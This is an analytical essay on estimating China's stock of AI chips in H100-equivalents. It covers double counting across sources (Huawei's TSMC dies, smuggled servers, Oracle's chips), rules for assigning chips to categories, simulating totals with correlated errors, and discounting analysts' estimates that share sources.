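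Counting Huawei's TSMC dies separately from the chips made with them could nearly double the domestic total. Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.16 million working 910Cs at a packaging yield of 80%. That is roughly 890,000 H100e, compared with 904,000 in ChinaTalk's domestic category. But most of the dies are already in that category, because its 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs would have required about 2.4 million dies, including those lost in assembly. If all of those came from TSMC, about 500,000 TSMC dies were left at the end of 2025. They could become roughly 200,000 working 910Cs, but they can't run anything until Huawei assembles them.

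Stockpiled memory can also be double-counted. Chinese buyers' 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory would be enough for about 1.3 million working 910Cs, or a million H100e. Adding that to the compute attributed to the dies would count every future chip twice, because each chip needs both dies and memory. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers chips and servers, so smuggled memory should be counted only through a forecast of Huawei's production.

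At the end of 2025, the remaining memory was enough for 280,000 working 910Cs, based on Epoch AI's estimate, and the remaining TSMC dies were enough for about 200,000. Each chip needs both, so the two stocks together make about 200,000 chips, not 480,000. The total could reach 280,000 if the Chinese manufacturer SMIC supplies the missing dies.

An Ascend with TSMC dies could reasonably count as either a domestic chip or an illicit import, as long as every source in the estimate follows the same definition. If the US Commerce Department's 200,000 Ascends are only the all-Chinese ones, as You and colleagues suggest, adding them to SemiAnalysis's 805,000 would count them twice. Using the department's count alone could leave some 600,000 Ascends with foreign parts out of every category, because the smuggling estimates cover Nvidia chips.

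ChinaTalk and Epoch AI avoid both errors by treating all finished Ascends as Chinese chips. This seems the best choice for a total in H100e, because where a die was made doesn't affect how much computing the finished chip can do. In a study of how well export controls work, it would make sense to list the chips with TSMC dies separately.

### Several reports of one shipment

The same batch of smuggled servers can appear in a court case about its diversion from the supply chain and in a newspaper report about its sale by dealers in China. For instance, the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times reported for April to July 2025 may include some of the $510 million in Supermicro servers that US prosecutors traced to China in April and May.

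Epoch AI notes that the Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Supermicro as a popular brand on the black market, but also mentioned Dell and Asus. Even knowing Supermicro's exact share would not settle the overlap, because other smugglers also sell its servers. The Financial Times total converts to about 44,000 H100e, and the whole Supermicro case to 141,000. The combined total is 185,000 H100e if no servers are in both, and 141,000 if all the servers in the Financial Times total came from the Supermicro case.

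Comparing the reports in dollars would understate the possible overlap. The $510 million is at the manufacturer's prices, and Epoch AI says gray-market prices can be 1.5 to 2 times as high. Dealers might therefore have sold those servers for $765 million to $1 billion, which could account for most or all of the amount the newspaper reported. The same servers come to about 29,000 H100e, or two thirds of the newspaper's total in that unit.

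This kind of overlap inflates the estimate more if the analyst scales up the known cases to allow for undetected smuggling. At Epoch AI's central values of 80% accuracy and 25% detection, each reported H100e adds 3.2 to the estimate, so counting 44,000 H100e twice would add about 141,000. Epoch AI avoids the problem by keeping the Financial Times total out of its list of diversions and using it only as evidence about resale.

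Epoch AI averages its diversion and resale estimates rather than adding them, because they measure the same chips at different stages. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. (If the buyer set up the scheme, Epoch AI treats the transfer from the shell company as the resale.) Averaging the estimates gives about 660,000 H100e. Adding their medians of 530,000 and 700,000 would count the same chips twice and give 1.23 million, roughly double the correct amount. The lists of individual diversion and resale cases also share five entries, worth about 9,000 H100e.

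Estimates for two routes can be added if no chip takes both. In Grunewald and Fist's model for 2024, for example, adding the estimates for small vendors and cloud fronts would count some chips twice if a front sold its chips through the same vendors.

A simpler mistake is to add together rising totals for the same company. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* puts Megaspeed's purchases at up to $2 billion, C4ADS gives $4.6 billion, and Evertiq cites more than $4.8 billion over two years. These figures largely cover the same purchases at different dates, so an analyst should use the latest complete one.

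Some cases that look related are probably separate. Epoch AI treats Megaspeed and "Company-1", the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro indictment, as different companies because Megaspeed reportedly bought its hardware from Nvidia and a server maker called Aivres. It therefore adds the two companies' chip counts together.

### Oracle's chips in the remainder

A bookkeeping mistake can be larger than any of these overlaps. In Epoch AI's data on chip owners, the "Other" category is a remainder:

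Other = all chips sold − chips of the named owners

On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". The chips were therefore counted both there and in Oracle's line, which inflated the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. The correction brought the total for owners into line with Epoch AI's total for chip sales. Comparing the two totals is a simple check, since the world's owners can't have more chips than manufacturers have sold.

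An extra million H100e is 5% of the world's compute but more than a third of ChinaTalk's total for China. The mistake did not involve chips owned by Chinese companies, but it could affect an estimate of how much compute they rent. King's ceiling of 9 million H100e for rented compute starts from Epoch AI's totals, including "Other". King published it five weeks after the correction, and the same method would have given about 10 million with the uncorrected data.

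Smuggled chips can cause the same problem. Epoch AI added them to its ownership data on April 30, 2026, but Nvidia had already counted them as ordinary sales to buyers outside China. The 660,000 H100e should therefore be reassigned from the original buyers to China, without changing the world total. Many of these chips are probably counted under "Other". Unless King's adjustment for "Other" already removed them, the ceiling for rented compute is up to 660,000 H100e too high, because chips inside China are not available to rent abroad.

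### Chips that no category catches

An estimate can also miss chips. ChinaTalk's counts for Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren stop around June 2025 and add up to about 37,000 H100e. If those five firms sold as much in the second half of 2025 as in all the time before, ChinaTalk's total is missing about another 37,000 H100e.

Differences in scope create larger gaps. Epoch AI's ownership data leave out the 204,000 H100e designed by smaller Chinese companies. Crediting rented chips to their owners prevents double counting, but anyone who uses the "China" category to measure usable compute misses all the chips that Chinese firms rent. Epoch AI's smuggling category covers only Nvidia chips, so it would miss a smuggled AMD chip.

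An analyst can also easily overlook chips that fall between categories, such as the H200s stored in Hong Kong or any missing Megaspeed chips that are in a warehouse. These chips don't belong in the usable total, but the analyst should list them separately because they could start running within weeks.

Countries face both problems when they add up their greenhouse-gas emissions. For example, a steelmaker's coke could count as a fuel or as a material in an industrial process. The guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assign it to industrial processes so that it counts once. If a country counts some emissions under a different heading, it marks the empty entry "included elsewhere" and says where they are. If it has no estimate, it marks the entry "not estimated" so that readers do not mistake the gap for a zero.

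An estimate of AI compute could use the same two labels. Under smuggled goods, it would mark Huawei's TSMC dies "included elsewhere: domestic production". It would mark Tsingmicro and Sunrise "not estimated". ChinaTalk mentions that it omits these firms, but a reader who sees only the four category totals would not know they are missing.

National emissions inventories can also be compiled by location or by use. A country's total normally includes the emissions from power plants on its own territory, even if they export the electricity, while consumption-based accounts assign those emissions to the buyers. Rented chips could likewise be counted by where they are or by who uses them. International flights and shipping don't clearly belong to any one country, so governments report the fuel sold for them in their countries on a separate line. Unused chips in warehouses could have a separate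 line too.

The comparison with emissions accounting is weaker for checking the result. Governments can check emissions reported by sector against national statistics on how much fuel the country produced, imported and exported. Analysts can do a similar check for the world's AI chips, as the Oracle correction shows, but they have no reliable total for the chips that entered China, so they can't find gaps in the estimate for China this way.

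### Assigning each chip

The analyst first has to choose the attribute that defines the total. For a total like ChinaTalk's, it is whether a company based in China could use the chip on December 31, 2025. Each chip then goes into the first category on this list that fits:

1. Parts, unfinished chips and chips that nobody in China can yet use: leave out of the total and list separately.
2. A chip in mainland China from a Chinese designer: domestic production, wherever its dies and memory came from.
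3. A chip in mainland China from a foreign designer, sold there legally: legal imports.
4. Any other chip in mainland China: smuggled.
5. A chip outside mainland China that a Chinese company can use: rented compute.

Location takes priority over ownership or tenancy because a chip is in only one place on a given date but may have several owners and customers. If Alibaba rented a Megaspeed chip in Malaysia in June and smugglers moved it to Shanghai in November, it counts as smuggled in a year-end total. An H20 that a Chinese company bought legally and installed in Malaysia goes into the last category, which, as in ChinaTalk's count, also covers chips that Chinese companies own abroad.

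An analyst who knows a chip's history can use these rules to decide which category it belongs in. But most sources give only totals, so the analyst also needs a table of possible overlaps. The amounts below are upper limits on double counting.

| Possible overlap | Where the chips may appear | Maximum (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's missing chips | Smuggled and rented | 111,000 |
| Chips at Megaspeed's sites | Alibaba's and Megaspeed's entries in rented compute | about 127,000 |
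| 68.4 megawatts of capacity | Megaspeed's and Zenlayer's entries in rented compute | about 65,000 |
| GB300s imported in November 2025 | Inside and on top of the 136,000 imports | 44,000 |
| Servers in the Financial Times report | Two lists of smuggling cases | 44,000 |

The maximum for Megaspeed's sites assumes that half of its 136,000 chips were Blackwells and the rest were H100s. Thairath Online says that more than half were Blackwells, so the maximum could be somewhat higher. Adding the five amounts together could overstate the total overlap, because the same chips may be counted in more than one of them. For instance, the 68.4 megawatts may be part of the capacity in Megaspeed's entry. Some of the amounts also depend on how the analyst built the estimate. For example, a smuggling model that multiplies the number of vendors by sales per vendor has no list of cases in which the same server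 could appear twice.

Finally, the analyst simulates the overlaps that remain uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rented total includes Megaspeed's missing chips, and that any number of them from zero to 50,000 (111,000 H100e) is equally likely to have gone to China. Half of the runs then subtract nothing, and the rest subtract a random amount between zero and 111,000 H100e. The average reduction is about 28,000 H100e, and 5% of runs subtract more than 100,000. These reductions are about 1% and 3.6% of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e.

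The analyst has to subtract overlaps between known cases before scaling those cases up for undetected smuggling or undiscovered leases. Overlaps between finished category totals, such as smuggled and rented, are subtracted at the end. The table's maximum for this second kind of overlap may be too low, since other cloud companies could also have moved chips to China undetected. If 20% of ChinaTalk's smuggled compute came from those companies' fleets and its rented total still included those chips, the overlap would be about 90,000 H100e.

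## Adding the categories by simulation when their errors are linked

ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, matches the sums of the low ends (1.75 million) and high ends (4.82 million) of its four categories' ranges. ChinaTalk describes simulations for smuggled chips and rented compute but doesn't explain how it combined the four ranges. It probably added the ends, since a match at both ends is unlikely to be a coincidence.

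That method assumes that the errors, the gaps between the estimates and the true values, are perfectly linked, so that whenever smuggling is at its 5th percentile, the other three categories and the total are at theirs. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014), a critique of bank capital rules, gives the general rule that percentiles add up when every part rises with a single common factor. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four categories are below their 5th percentiles is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

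### The total with independent errors

To find the range for independent errors, we can fit a lognormal distribution to each of ChinaTalk's ranges:

s = ln(high end ÷ low end) ÷ 3.29

median = √(low end × high end)

Here s is the standard deviation of the category's logarithm, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve. The standard deviation measures how far values typically fall from the mean, and the variance is its square.

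| Category | Fitted median (H100e) | Mean (H100e) | Standard deviation (H100e) | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 474,000 | 477,000 | 53,000 | 1% |
| Smuggled chips | 510,000 | 607,000 | 391,000 | 47% |
| Domestic production | 785,000 | 802,000 | 166,000 | 8% |
| Rented compute | 1,039,000 | 1,099,000 | 377,000 | 44% |

If a simulation draws the four categories independently and adds them, the total has a median of about 2.9 million H100e and a 90% interval of about 2.2 to 4.0 million. This interval is about 40% narrower than ChinaTalk's.

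The lognormal fits domestic production worse than it fits the other categories, because ChinaTalk's range extends further below the median than above it. Using a distribution with a longer lower tail, while keeping ChinaTalk's median of 904,000, raises both ends of the total's interval by less than 100,000.

The four fitted medians sum to 2.8 million, slightly less than the median of the simulated total, because the medians of skewed distributions don't generally add up. The mean of the total is always the sum of the category means, 3.0 million here, however the errors are linked. When the errors are independent, the total is less skewed than its parts, so its median is closer to its mean.

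ChinaTalk calculated its range for smuggled chips by adding the low ends of the 2024 and 2025 estimates together, and likewise the high ends. Epoch AI simulated the sum of the same two estimates, measured in chips. The ranges were 17,000 to 772,000 for 2024 and 123,000 to 388,000 for 2025, so adding the ends would give 140,000 to 1.16 million. The simulated total has a narrower range, from 191,000 to 1.01 million. Its median is 378,000, which is higher than the 352,000 found by adding the medians for the two years.

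### Where the links come from

Correlation measures the link between two errors on a scale from −1 to +1. It is positive if the errors tend to be in the same direction and negative if they tend to be in opposite directions.

Estimates that share an input have positively linked errors. ChinaTalk says its range for domestic chips is wide mainly because the H100e conversion factors are uncertain, especially Huawei's. The 910B and 910C use the same kind of die, so an error in the die's rated speed affects both. If the true speed is 10% lower than rated, the domestic total falls by 70,000 H100e, with 20,000 from the 910Bs and 50,000 from the 910Cs. If the two chips' factors had independent errors of 10%, the typical combined error would be about 54,000 H100e, because the errors would sometimes offset each other.

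Shared inputs also link the errors in different categories. The estimates of smuggled chips and of chips in Southeast Asian data centers both include Blackwells. If fewer Blackwells had reached the region by the end of 2025 than analysts think, both estimates are too high.

The most important positive link is probably that estimates of smuggled chips and rented compute both rely on what reporters found and a guess about what they missed. If companies in Southeast Asia hide their dealings with Chinese customers better than analysts assume, both estimates are too low.

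Epoch AI warns that its ranges for different chip owners may be correlated, because they share the uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold. If the estimate of Nvidia's total sales is too low, the estimates for all the owners tend to be too low, which tends to make their errors positively correlated. But for any given total, more chips for one owner means fewer for the others, which tends to make their errors negatively correlated.

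This second effect is weak for smuggled and rented chips. King's subtraction leaves at most 9 million H100e that Chinese customers could rent, and ChinaTalk's median for rented compute is about 11% of that. If smugglers took 500,000 H100e more from this pool than analysts think, Chinese customers renting 11% of the rest would have about 55,000 H100e less. The resulting correlation is about −0.1. The trade-off is one-for-one only when the same chip could be in either category, as with Megaspeed's missing chips.

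Demand should create a negative link too. A Chinese company that can't get enough legal or domestic chips has more reason to smuggle or rent. Grunewald's forecast for 2026 has the opposite link. He models smuggling as a share of other supply, so it falls when other chips are scarce, a quirk he acknowledges.

The way smuggling responds to other supply affects the width of the total's range. Suppose, using invented numbers, that other supply is 500,000 chips, give or take 200,000, and smuggling is 100,000 in the central case. If smuggling is always 20% of other supply, the total runs from 360,000 to 840,000. If smugglers instead make up a fifth of any shortfall from 500,000 and cut back by a fifth of any surplus, the total runs from 440,000 to 760,000, a range two-thirds as wide.

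For a given level of overall demand, a negative link seems more plausible for chips that can replace one another. Grunewald's assumption still has some basis, since a boom in Chinese AI spending could raise purchases through every channel.

The correlation between yearly legal imports and yearly smuggling is a poor guide to the correlation between the errors in their estimates, because the errors include only what analysts failed to anticipate. The ban on H20 sales in April 2025 reduced legal imports and probably increased smuggling, but analysts know about the ban, and ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025 accounts for it. The ban would link the errors only to the extent that analysts misjudge both its effect on imports and its effect on smuggling.

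### How much links change the total

For four categories with standard deviations σ₁ to σ₄ and a correlation ρ between each pair, the variance of the total is:

variance = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄² + 2 × (ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + ρ₁₄σ₁σ₄ + ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃ + ρ₂₄σ₂σ₄ + ρ₃₄σ₃σ₄)

If the errors are independent, the part in parentheses is zero and the total's standard deviation is about 570,000 H100e. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors for smuggled chips and rented compute raises it to about 690,000 H100e. The same correlation between legal imports and domestic production, on its own, would add less than 10,000 H100e. An analyst should therefore spend the most effort on the correlation between smuggled chips and rented compute, out of the six.

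The next table shows the effect on the 90% interval for the fitted distributions. The correlations are between the categories' logarithms.

| Links between errors | 90% interval for the total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| −0.5 between smuggled and rented, no others | 2.4 to 3.8 million |
| None | 2.2 to 4.0 million |
| +0.5 between smuggled and rented, no others | 2.1 to 4.3 million |
| +0.5 between every pair | 2.0 to 4.5 million |
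| Perfect links between all four | 1.75 to 4.8 million |

The third row seems the most realistic. The shared blind spot and the uncertain number of Blackwells probably outweigh the small trade-off in supply, but they have little to do with Nvidia's legal sales or Huawei's factories. ChinaTalk's wider range is safer than one that assumes independence, but it is hard to think of a cause that would make all four estimates wrong in the same direction and to the same degree.

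Links between errors matter more for extreme values. The probability that China has over 4 million H100e is between 5% and 6% if the errors are independent and about 14% if they are perfectly linked.

Correcting a category's range can change the total's interval more than any of these links. An upper end of 3 million H100e for rented compute fits the evidence on leases better than 1.8 million. With that change and independent errors, the total's interval is about 2.3 to 5.1 million H100e. Its upper end is higher than the one ChinaTalk's own ranges give even when the errors are perfectly linked.

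### Vendors, months and years

The same choice arises within a category. The vendor model for smuggled chips can draw either one average sales figure for all dealers or a separate figure for each.

The total for exactly 75 dealers has a mean of about 200,000 chips whether the simulation uses one shared draw or 75 independent draws. The 90% interval is 21,000 to 650,000 chips with one shared draw, but only about 155,000 to 260,000 with independent draws, because dealers who sell more than expected offset those who sell less.

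Epoch AI considers the first interval unrealistically wide and the second unrealistically narrow. Dealers differ from one another, but they also depend on the same supply of chips and the same customs officers. Epoch AI therefore gives each dealer an individual factor and applies a shared market shock to all of them:

sales of one vendor = typical sales × market shock × individual factor

If the market shock and the individual factors each account for half the variance in the logarithm of a vendor's sales, the interval for 75 vendors is about 45,000 to 520,000. Adding more vendors would hardly narrow it, because the individual factors already average out and the market shock, which all the vendors share, does not.

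Splitting a year into parts causes a similar problem. Epoch AI models 2025 in three periods: before, during and after the H20 ban. If the draws for the three periods were independent, their errors would partly cancel out. The estimate for 2025 would then look more certain than the estimate for 2024, which uses a single draw, only because the model splits 2025 into periods.

Epoch AI corrects this with a year shock, a random factor that multiplies all three periods. Its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the factor is between about 0.44 and 2.3 in 90% of runs. Epoch AI chose 0.5 to make the spread for 2025 match the spread for 2024 on a logarithmic scale.

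In a simplified case, a year has three equal periods, each uncertain by a factor of 3. If their errors are independent, the year's total is uncertain by a factor of only about 2. Adding the year shock raises this to about 2.9, nearly the original uncertainty. Such a shock should have a mean of 1. A lognormal shock with a median of 1 and this spread has a mean of 1.13, so it would also raise the expected amount of smuggling by 13%.

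The simulation also needs to link errors in different years. Epoch AI's combined estimate runs from 64,000 to 419,000 H100e for 2024 and from 189,000 to 1.29 million for 2025. Independent errors would give a two-year range of about 340,000 to 1.5 million, while adding the two low ends and the two high ends would give 253,000 to 1.7 million. Epoch AI's two-year range falls between these, at 294,000 to 1.6 million. This makes sense because a wrong guess about the share of smuggling that investigators detect would affect both years.

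### Building links into a simulation

The simplest way to link two categories is to use the same random draw for any input they have in common. For example, each run of a simulation could draw the share of Blackwells among chips in Southeast Asia once and use it for both smuggled and rented chips. The analyst then doesn't have to guess a correlation, because using the same draw produces one.

If the common cause is harder to model directly, a common factor can represent it. Let Z be a random number from a standard bell curve that stands for how much reporters missed. Each category also gets its own independent random number E:

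ln(category) = ln(median) + s × (b × Z + √(1 − b²) × E)

The value of b, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly a category depends on the common factor. The correlation between two categories' logarithms is the product of their b values, so using 0.7 for both smuggled and rented gives a correlation of 0.49. If only one of the two values is negative, the errors tend to go in opposite directions.

Suppose one run draws Z = 1, meaning reporters missed more than expected, and the categories' own draws are −0.5 for smuggled chips and 0.3 for rented compute. Smuggled chips then come to about 624,000 H100e and rented compute to 1.41 million. Both are above their medians, even though smuggling's own draw was negative.

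A rank method is more convenient when the analyst already has simulated values for each category. Iman and Conover introduced the standard version in 1982. It keeps every value unchanged and changes only how the values are paired. For example, an analyst might have three simulated values for smuggled chips (200,000, 450,000 and 1.3 million) and three for rented compute (600,000, 1 million and 1.8 million). Pairing them in the same order gives totals of 800,000, 1.45 million and 3.1 million. Pairing them in opposite orders gives 2 million, 1.45 million and 1.9 million. Both sets of totals have the same average, but the first is far more spread out.

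To get a correlation between these extremes, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Generate a reference table of random numbers, with one column per category and the desired correlations between columns.
2. Replace each number in the table with its rank in its column.
3. Reorder each category's simulated values so that they have the same ranks as the matching column.
4. Add the values in each row to get simulated totals.

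aggregate's *Working With Samples*, part of the manual for an actuarial software package, demonstrates the method on four lognormal distributions with only 20 values each. For a target correlation of 0.8, the reordered values had a correlation of 0.85, while a target of 0.4 produced 0.26. Larger samples usually come much closer. This approach would suit ChinaTalk's two simulations, since an analyst could link their 200,000 results without rebuilding either model.

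The chosen correlations must be consistent with each other. If smuggled and rented compute have a correlation of +0.9, and rented and domestic compute do too, smuggled and domestic compute cannot have a correlation of −0.9. The software stops with an error if an analyst enters an inconsistent set. Common factors avoid this problem because every choice of b gives a consistent set.

Copulas describe links in a more general way. A copula is a function that gives the probability of different combinations of percentiles, separately from the values at those percentiles. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, explain the theorem behind this separation, which the mathematician Abe Sklar announced in 1959:

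F(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂), F₃(x₃), F₄(x₄))

F is the probability that every category is at or below its given value, F₁ to F₄ are the probabilities for each category alone, and C is the copula. So an analyst can keep ChinaTalk's four ranges and try different copulas. The most common is the normal copula. To use it, a simulation draws correlated numbers from bell curves, converts each to a percentile, and looks up the category's value at that percentile. The Iman-Conover method does essentially the same thing if its reference table comes from bell curves.

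Other copulas allow extreme values to occur together more often. With a t-copula, two quantities can have a correlation of zero and still tend to be extreme in the same runs. This might suit smuggled and rented chips if the analyst thinks their ordinary errors are nearly unrelated but a large hidden network could make the estimates of both far too low. Analysts can't use data to choose a copula, because nobody has a series of past estimates of both categories with the true values. Common factors are therefore easier to defend, since readers can dispute a named cause more easily than a type of copula.

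### When the links are unknown

Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, objected that analysts routinely assume independence without evidence, partly because most simulation software defaults to it. Ferson multiplied two lognormal quantities with medians of 2 and 5 and asked how often the product exceeds 14. A simulation with independent draws gives 6.5%. If nothing is known about how the quantities are linked, the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 25%.

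Rerunning the simulation with every correlation from −1 to +1 doesn't cover that whole range. Strong positive dependence roughly doubles the 6.5%, but some forms of dependence that a single correlation can't describe give still higher values. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) add in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* that a correlation coefficient gives rather little information unless the analyst also knows the form of the relationship. They call the idea that analysts can ignore dependence a "pernicious" myth.

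The criticism applies more to how people use Monte Carlo simulation than to the method itself, which can include any link between errors that the analyst specifies. But the simulation can't detect a missing link. Running 200,000 draws instead of 2,000 makes the percentiles more precise but doesn't correct a false assumption of independence.

Mathematicians have worked out how far a total can vary when only the distributions of its parts are known. Andrey Kolmogorov posed the question, and his student Makarov answered it for two quantities in 1981. Rüschendorf found the same answer independently. For the 95th percentile of a sum, the highest possible value is:

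the smallest value of [(95% + u) percentile of the first + (100% − u) percentile of the second], for u between 0% and 5%

For smuggled and rented chips, the bound is smallest near u = 2%. At that point, it is the sum of the 97th percentile of smuggled chips, about 1.55 million H100e, and the 98th percentile of rented compute, about 2.06 million, which comes to 3.6 million. The 95th percentile of the total is about 2.7 million if the errors are independent and 3.1 million if they are perfectly linked.

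Perfect correlation therefore doesn't give the highest possible value for an upper percentile. It puts the largest values of every category in the same few runs. Those runs have very large totals, but the 95th percentile is the smallest total in the top 5% of runs, so raising the largest totals further doesn't change it. The percentile rises if extreme values of smuggling occur with only moderately high values of rented compute, and vice versa, because the totals in the top 5% are then closer together. Embrechts and colleagues note that this often confuses practitioners, who expect the highest correlation to produce the highest risk.

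The question is harder for more than two categories. Puccetti and Wang note that there is one agreed notion of perfect positive dependence for any number of quantities, but several competing notions of extreme negative dependence for three or more. Two errors can be exact opposites, but three cannot all be opposites of one another. If the errors for smuggling and domestic production are both opposite to the error for rented compute, they move in the same direction as each other.

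For ChinaTalk's four categories, an analyst can use a simpler limit. Rüschendorf (2024) gives a bound that holds whatever the links:

95th percentile of the total ≤ sum of each category's average value within its own top 5%

For the fitted distributions, these averages are about 598,000 H100e for legal imports, 1.77 million for smuggled chips, 1.20 million for domestic production and 2.09 million for rented compute. They add up to 5.7 million, 17% more than the 4.8 million from adding the 95th percentiles. Adding the averages within each category's bottom 5% gives the corresponding bound for the 5th percentile, 1.6 million. So if the four ranges are right, the 90% interval for the total can't extend beyond 1.6 to 5.7 million, however the errors are linked.

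The formula doesn't guarantee that any arrangement reaches 5.7 million. An analyst can search for the worst arrangement with the rearrangement algorithm, which Puccetti and Rüschendorf introduced in 2012 and improved with Embrechts a year later. The algorithm starts with the top 5% of simulated values in each category. It then reorders one category at a time, putting its largest value next to the smallest sum of the other three, its second largest next to the second smallest sum, and so on. It stops when the smallest total barely rises. *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (Hofert, Memartoluie and colleagues, 2015) presents a faster and more reliable version, which is available in the R package qrmtools.

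The gap between perfect correlation and the worst case grows as the distributions become more skewed and the percentile more extreme. In aggregate's example with three strongly skewed lognormals, the worst-case 99th percentile is 45% higher than under perfect correlation. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) gives a loan example in which 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of default and correlations below 0.1. The worst-case loss at the 99.9th percentile is 50 times what someone would calculate if they had not seen such a rare event. A 90% interval for four categories is much less sensitive to how the errors are linked, which is a good reason not to report a 99.9th percentile for China's compute.

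Ferson and colleagues show that dependence between two inputs rarely matters when one of them is only an interval, with no probabilities inside it. Adding King's bounds for rented compute, 670,000 to 9 million H100e, to a distribution for the other categories gives a pair of limits that already covers every possible link. Those limits are very wide, so this approach is little help to an analyst who wants a useful range.

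The worst-case bound of 5.7 million is most useful as a check on a simulation. If the simulation's 95th percentile is above 5.7 million, the simulation contains a mistake or uses wider ranges than ChinaTalk's. For the 95th percentile to reach the bound, the errors would all have to be high together but offset one another within the most extreme 5% of cases. Neither a shared blind spot nor a limited supply of chips would produce that pattern so precisely.

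## Combining analysts' estimates when they share sources

A simulation of China's total AI compute needs one distribution for each category, but several analysts have estimated the number of smuggled chips and Huawei's output. These analysts read the same newspapers and build on one another's models, so four estimates that agree are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. The first step in combining them is to trace each number to its origin.

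### Who relies on whom

| Estimate | Taken from other analysts | Other main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, smuggling in 2024 | Nothing | Wall Street Journal, New York Times, The Information, Financial Times, online listings |
| ChinaTalk, smuggling | Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024 | Financial Times, Supermicro case |
| Epoch AI, resale | Grunewald and Fist's vendor numbers and sales per vendor | Wall Street Journal, New York Times, Financial Times |
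| Epoch AI, diversion | Nothing | Indictments, Bloomberg on Megaspeed, other reporting |
| You and colleagues, Huawei | SemiAnalysis's count of 910Cs | 36kr, Bernstein, Bloomberg |
| ChinaTalk, Huawei and legal imports | Epoch AI's chip counts | Nothing |
| Juniewicz, trade gap | Nothing | Chinese and Malaysian customs records |

Newspaper investigations have greatly affected the smuggling estimates. In October 2023, before most of them appeared, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. With the new reporting, their median for that year rose to 140,000, eleven times as many. If dealers exaggerated their sales to reporters, the estimates from Grunewald and Fist, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI's resale model are all too high.

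Epoch AI points out that its median is well inside the other analysts' intervals, and that their medians are inside its own interval. Since the resale model reuses the earlier inputs, this agreement was likely even if the inputs are wrong. Zakaria, Grunewald and Fist also gave Epoch AI feedback on its report, which probably removed some mistakes but may have made the estimates more similar.

Analysts' estimates of shares of the total can also agree because they share sources. In November 2026 Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's compute, and ChinaTalk's figures give 52%. But ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate starts from a model Grunewald helped build, so the two shares are not independent.

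SemiAnalysis counted about 703,000 Huawei 910Cs for 2024 and 2025 together. You et al. rounded this down to 650,000, and ChinaTalk copied the 650,000. All three figures therefore come from one count, though a reader could mistake them for three independent ones. Bernstein's count is more likely to be independent, but Bernstein and SemiAnalysis both gave a figure of 450,000 910Bs for 2024, so they may have shared a source.

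Published datasets can hide shared sources. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch AI built its smuggling estimate into its data on chip owners. An analyst who takes a Chinese total from those data, including the smuggled category, can't use that total to confirm the smuggling estimate.

### The effective number of analysts

Suppose n analysts estimate the same quantity. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and each pair of errors has the correlation r. The variance of their average is:

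variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With k independent analysts, it would be σ² ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of analysts:

k = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that n equally accurate analysts, with correlation r between each pair's errors, are equivalent to k = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For four analysts with r = 0.8, k is 4 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.18. As n grows, k approaches 1 ÷ r, so at r = 0.8 no number of analysts is equivalent to more than 1.25 independent ones.

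| Correlation of errors | 2 analysts | 4 analysts | 10 analysts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The limit exists because averaging removes only the errors that differ between analysts. If they all believe the same exaggerated newspaper report, the exaggeration remains in the average, however many analysts take part.

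Correlated errors make the pooled range much wider. Suppose each of the four analysts is uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction. If their errors are independent, the pooled estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.7. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.8, that factor rises to about 2.75, hardly better than a single analyst's estimate.

Clemen and Winkler also found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. At r = 0.8, a fifth analyst raises the effective number by 0.014. An independent source with a range twice as wide as the analysts' would add 0.25, nearly eighteen times as much. A crude estimate from customs records could therefore be more useful than another careful version of the vendor model.

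### Judging the correlation

Analysts have to estimate r by judgment, because measuring it would require comparing a long record of past estimates with the true values, and nobody has such a record for smuggled chips. Several methods can make that judgment less arbitrary.

An analyst can estimate the correlation between two estimates from how much of their uncertainty comes from shared inputs. In Grunewald and Fist's vendor model, the range for sales per vendor accounts for about 86% of the variance of the estimate's logarithm, and the number of vendors accounts for the rest. If a second analyst uses the same sales range but estimates the number of vendors separately, with the same uncertainty, the two results have a correlation of about 0.86. Similarly, if two analysts each average five equally reliable reports and have four of them in common, their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

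It may be easier to think about a probability. Let p be the chance that two analysts are wrong in the same direction. If the errors (or their logarithms) follow a bell curve:

r = sin(π × (p − 0.5))

A 70% chance of erring in the same direction corresponds to r = 0.59, and an 80% chance to r = 0.81.

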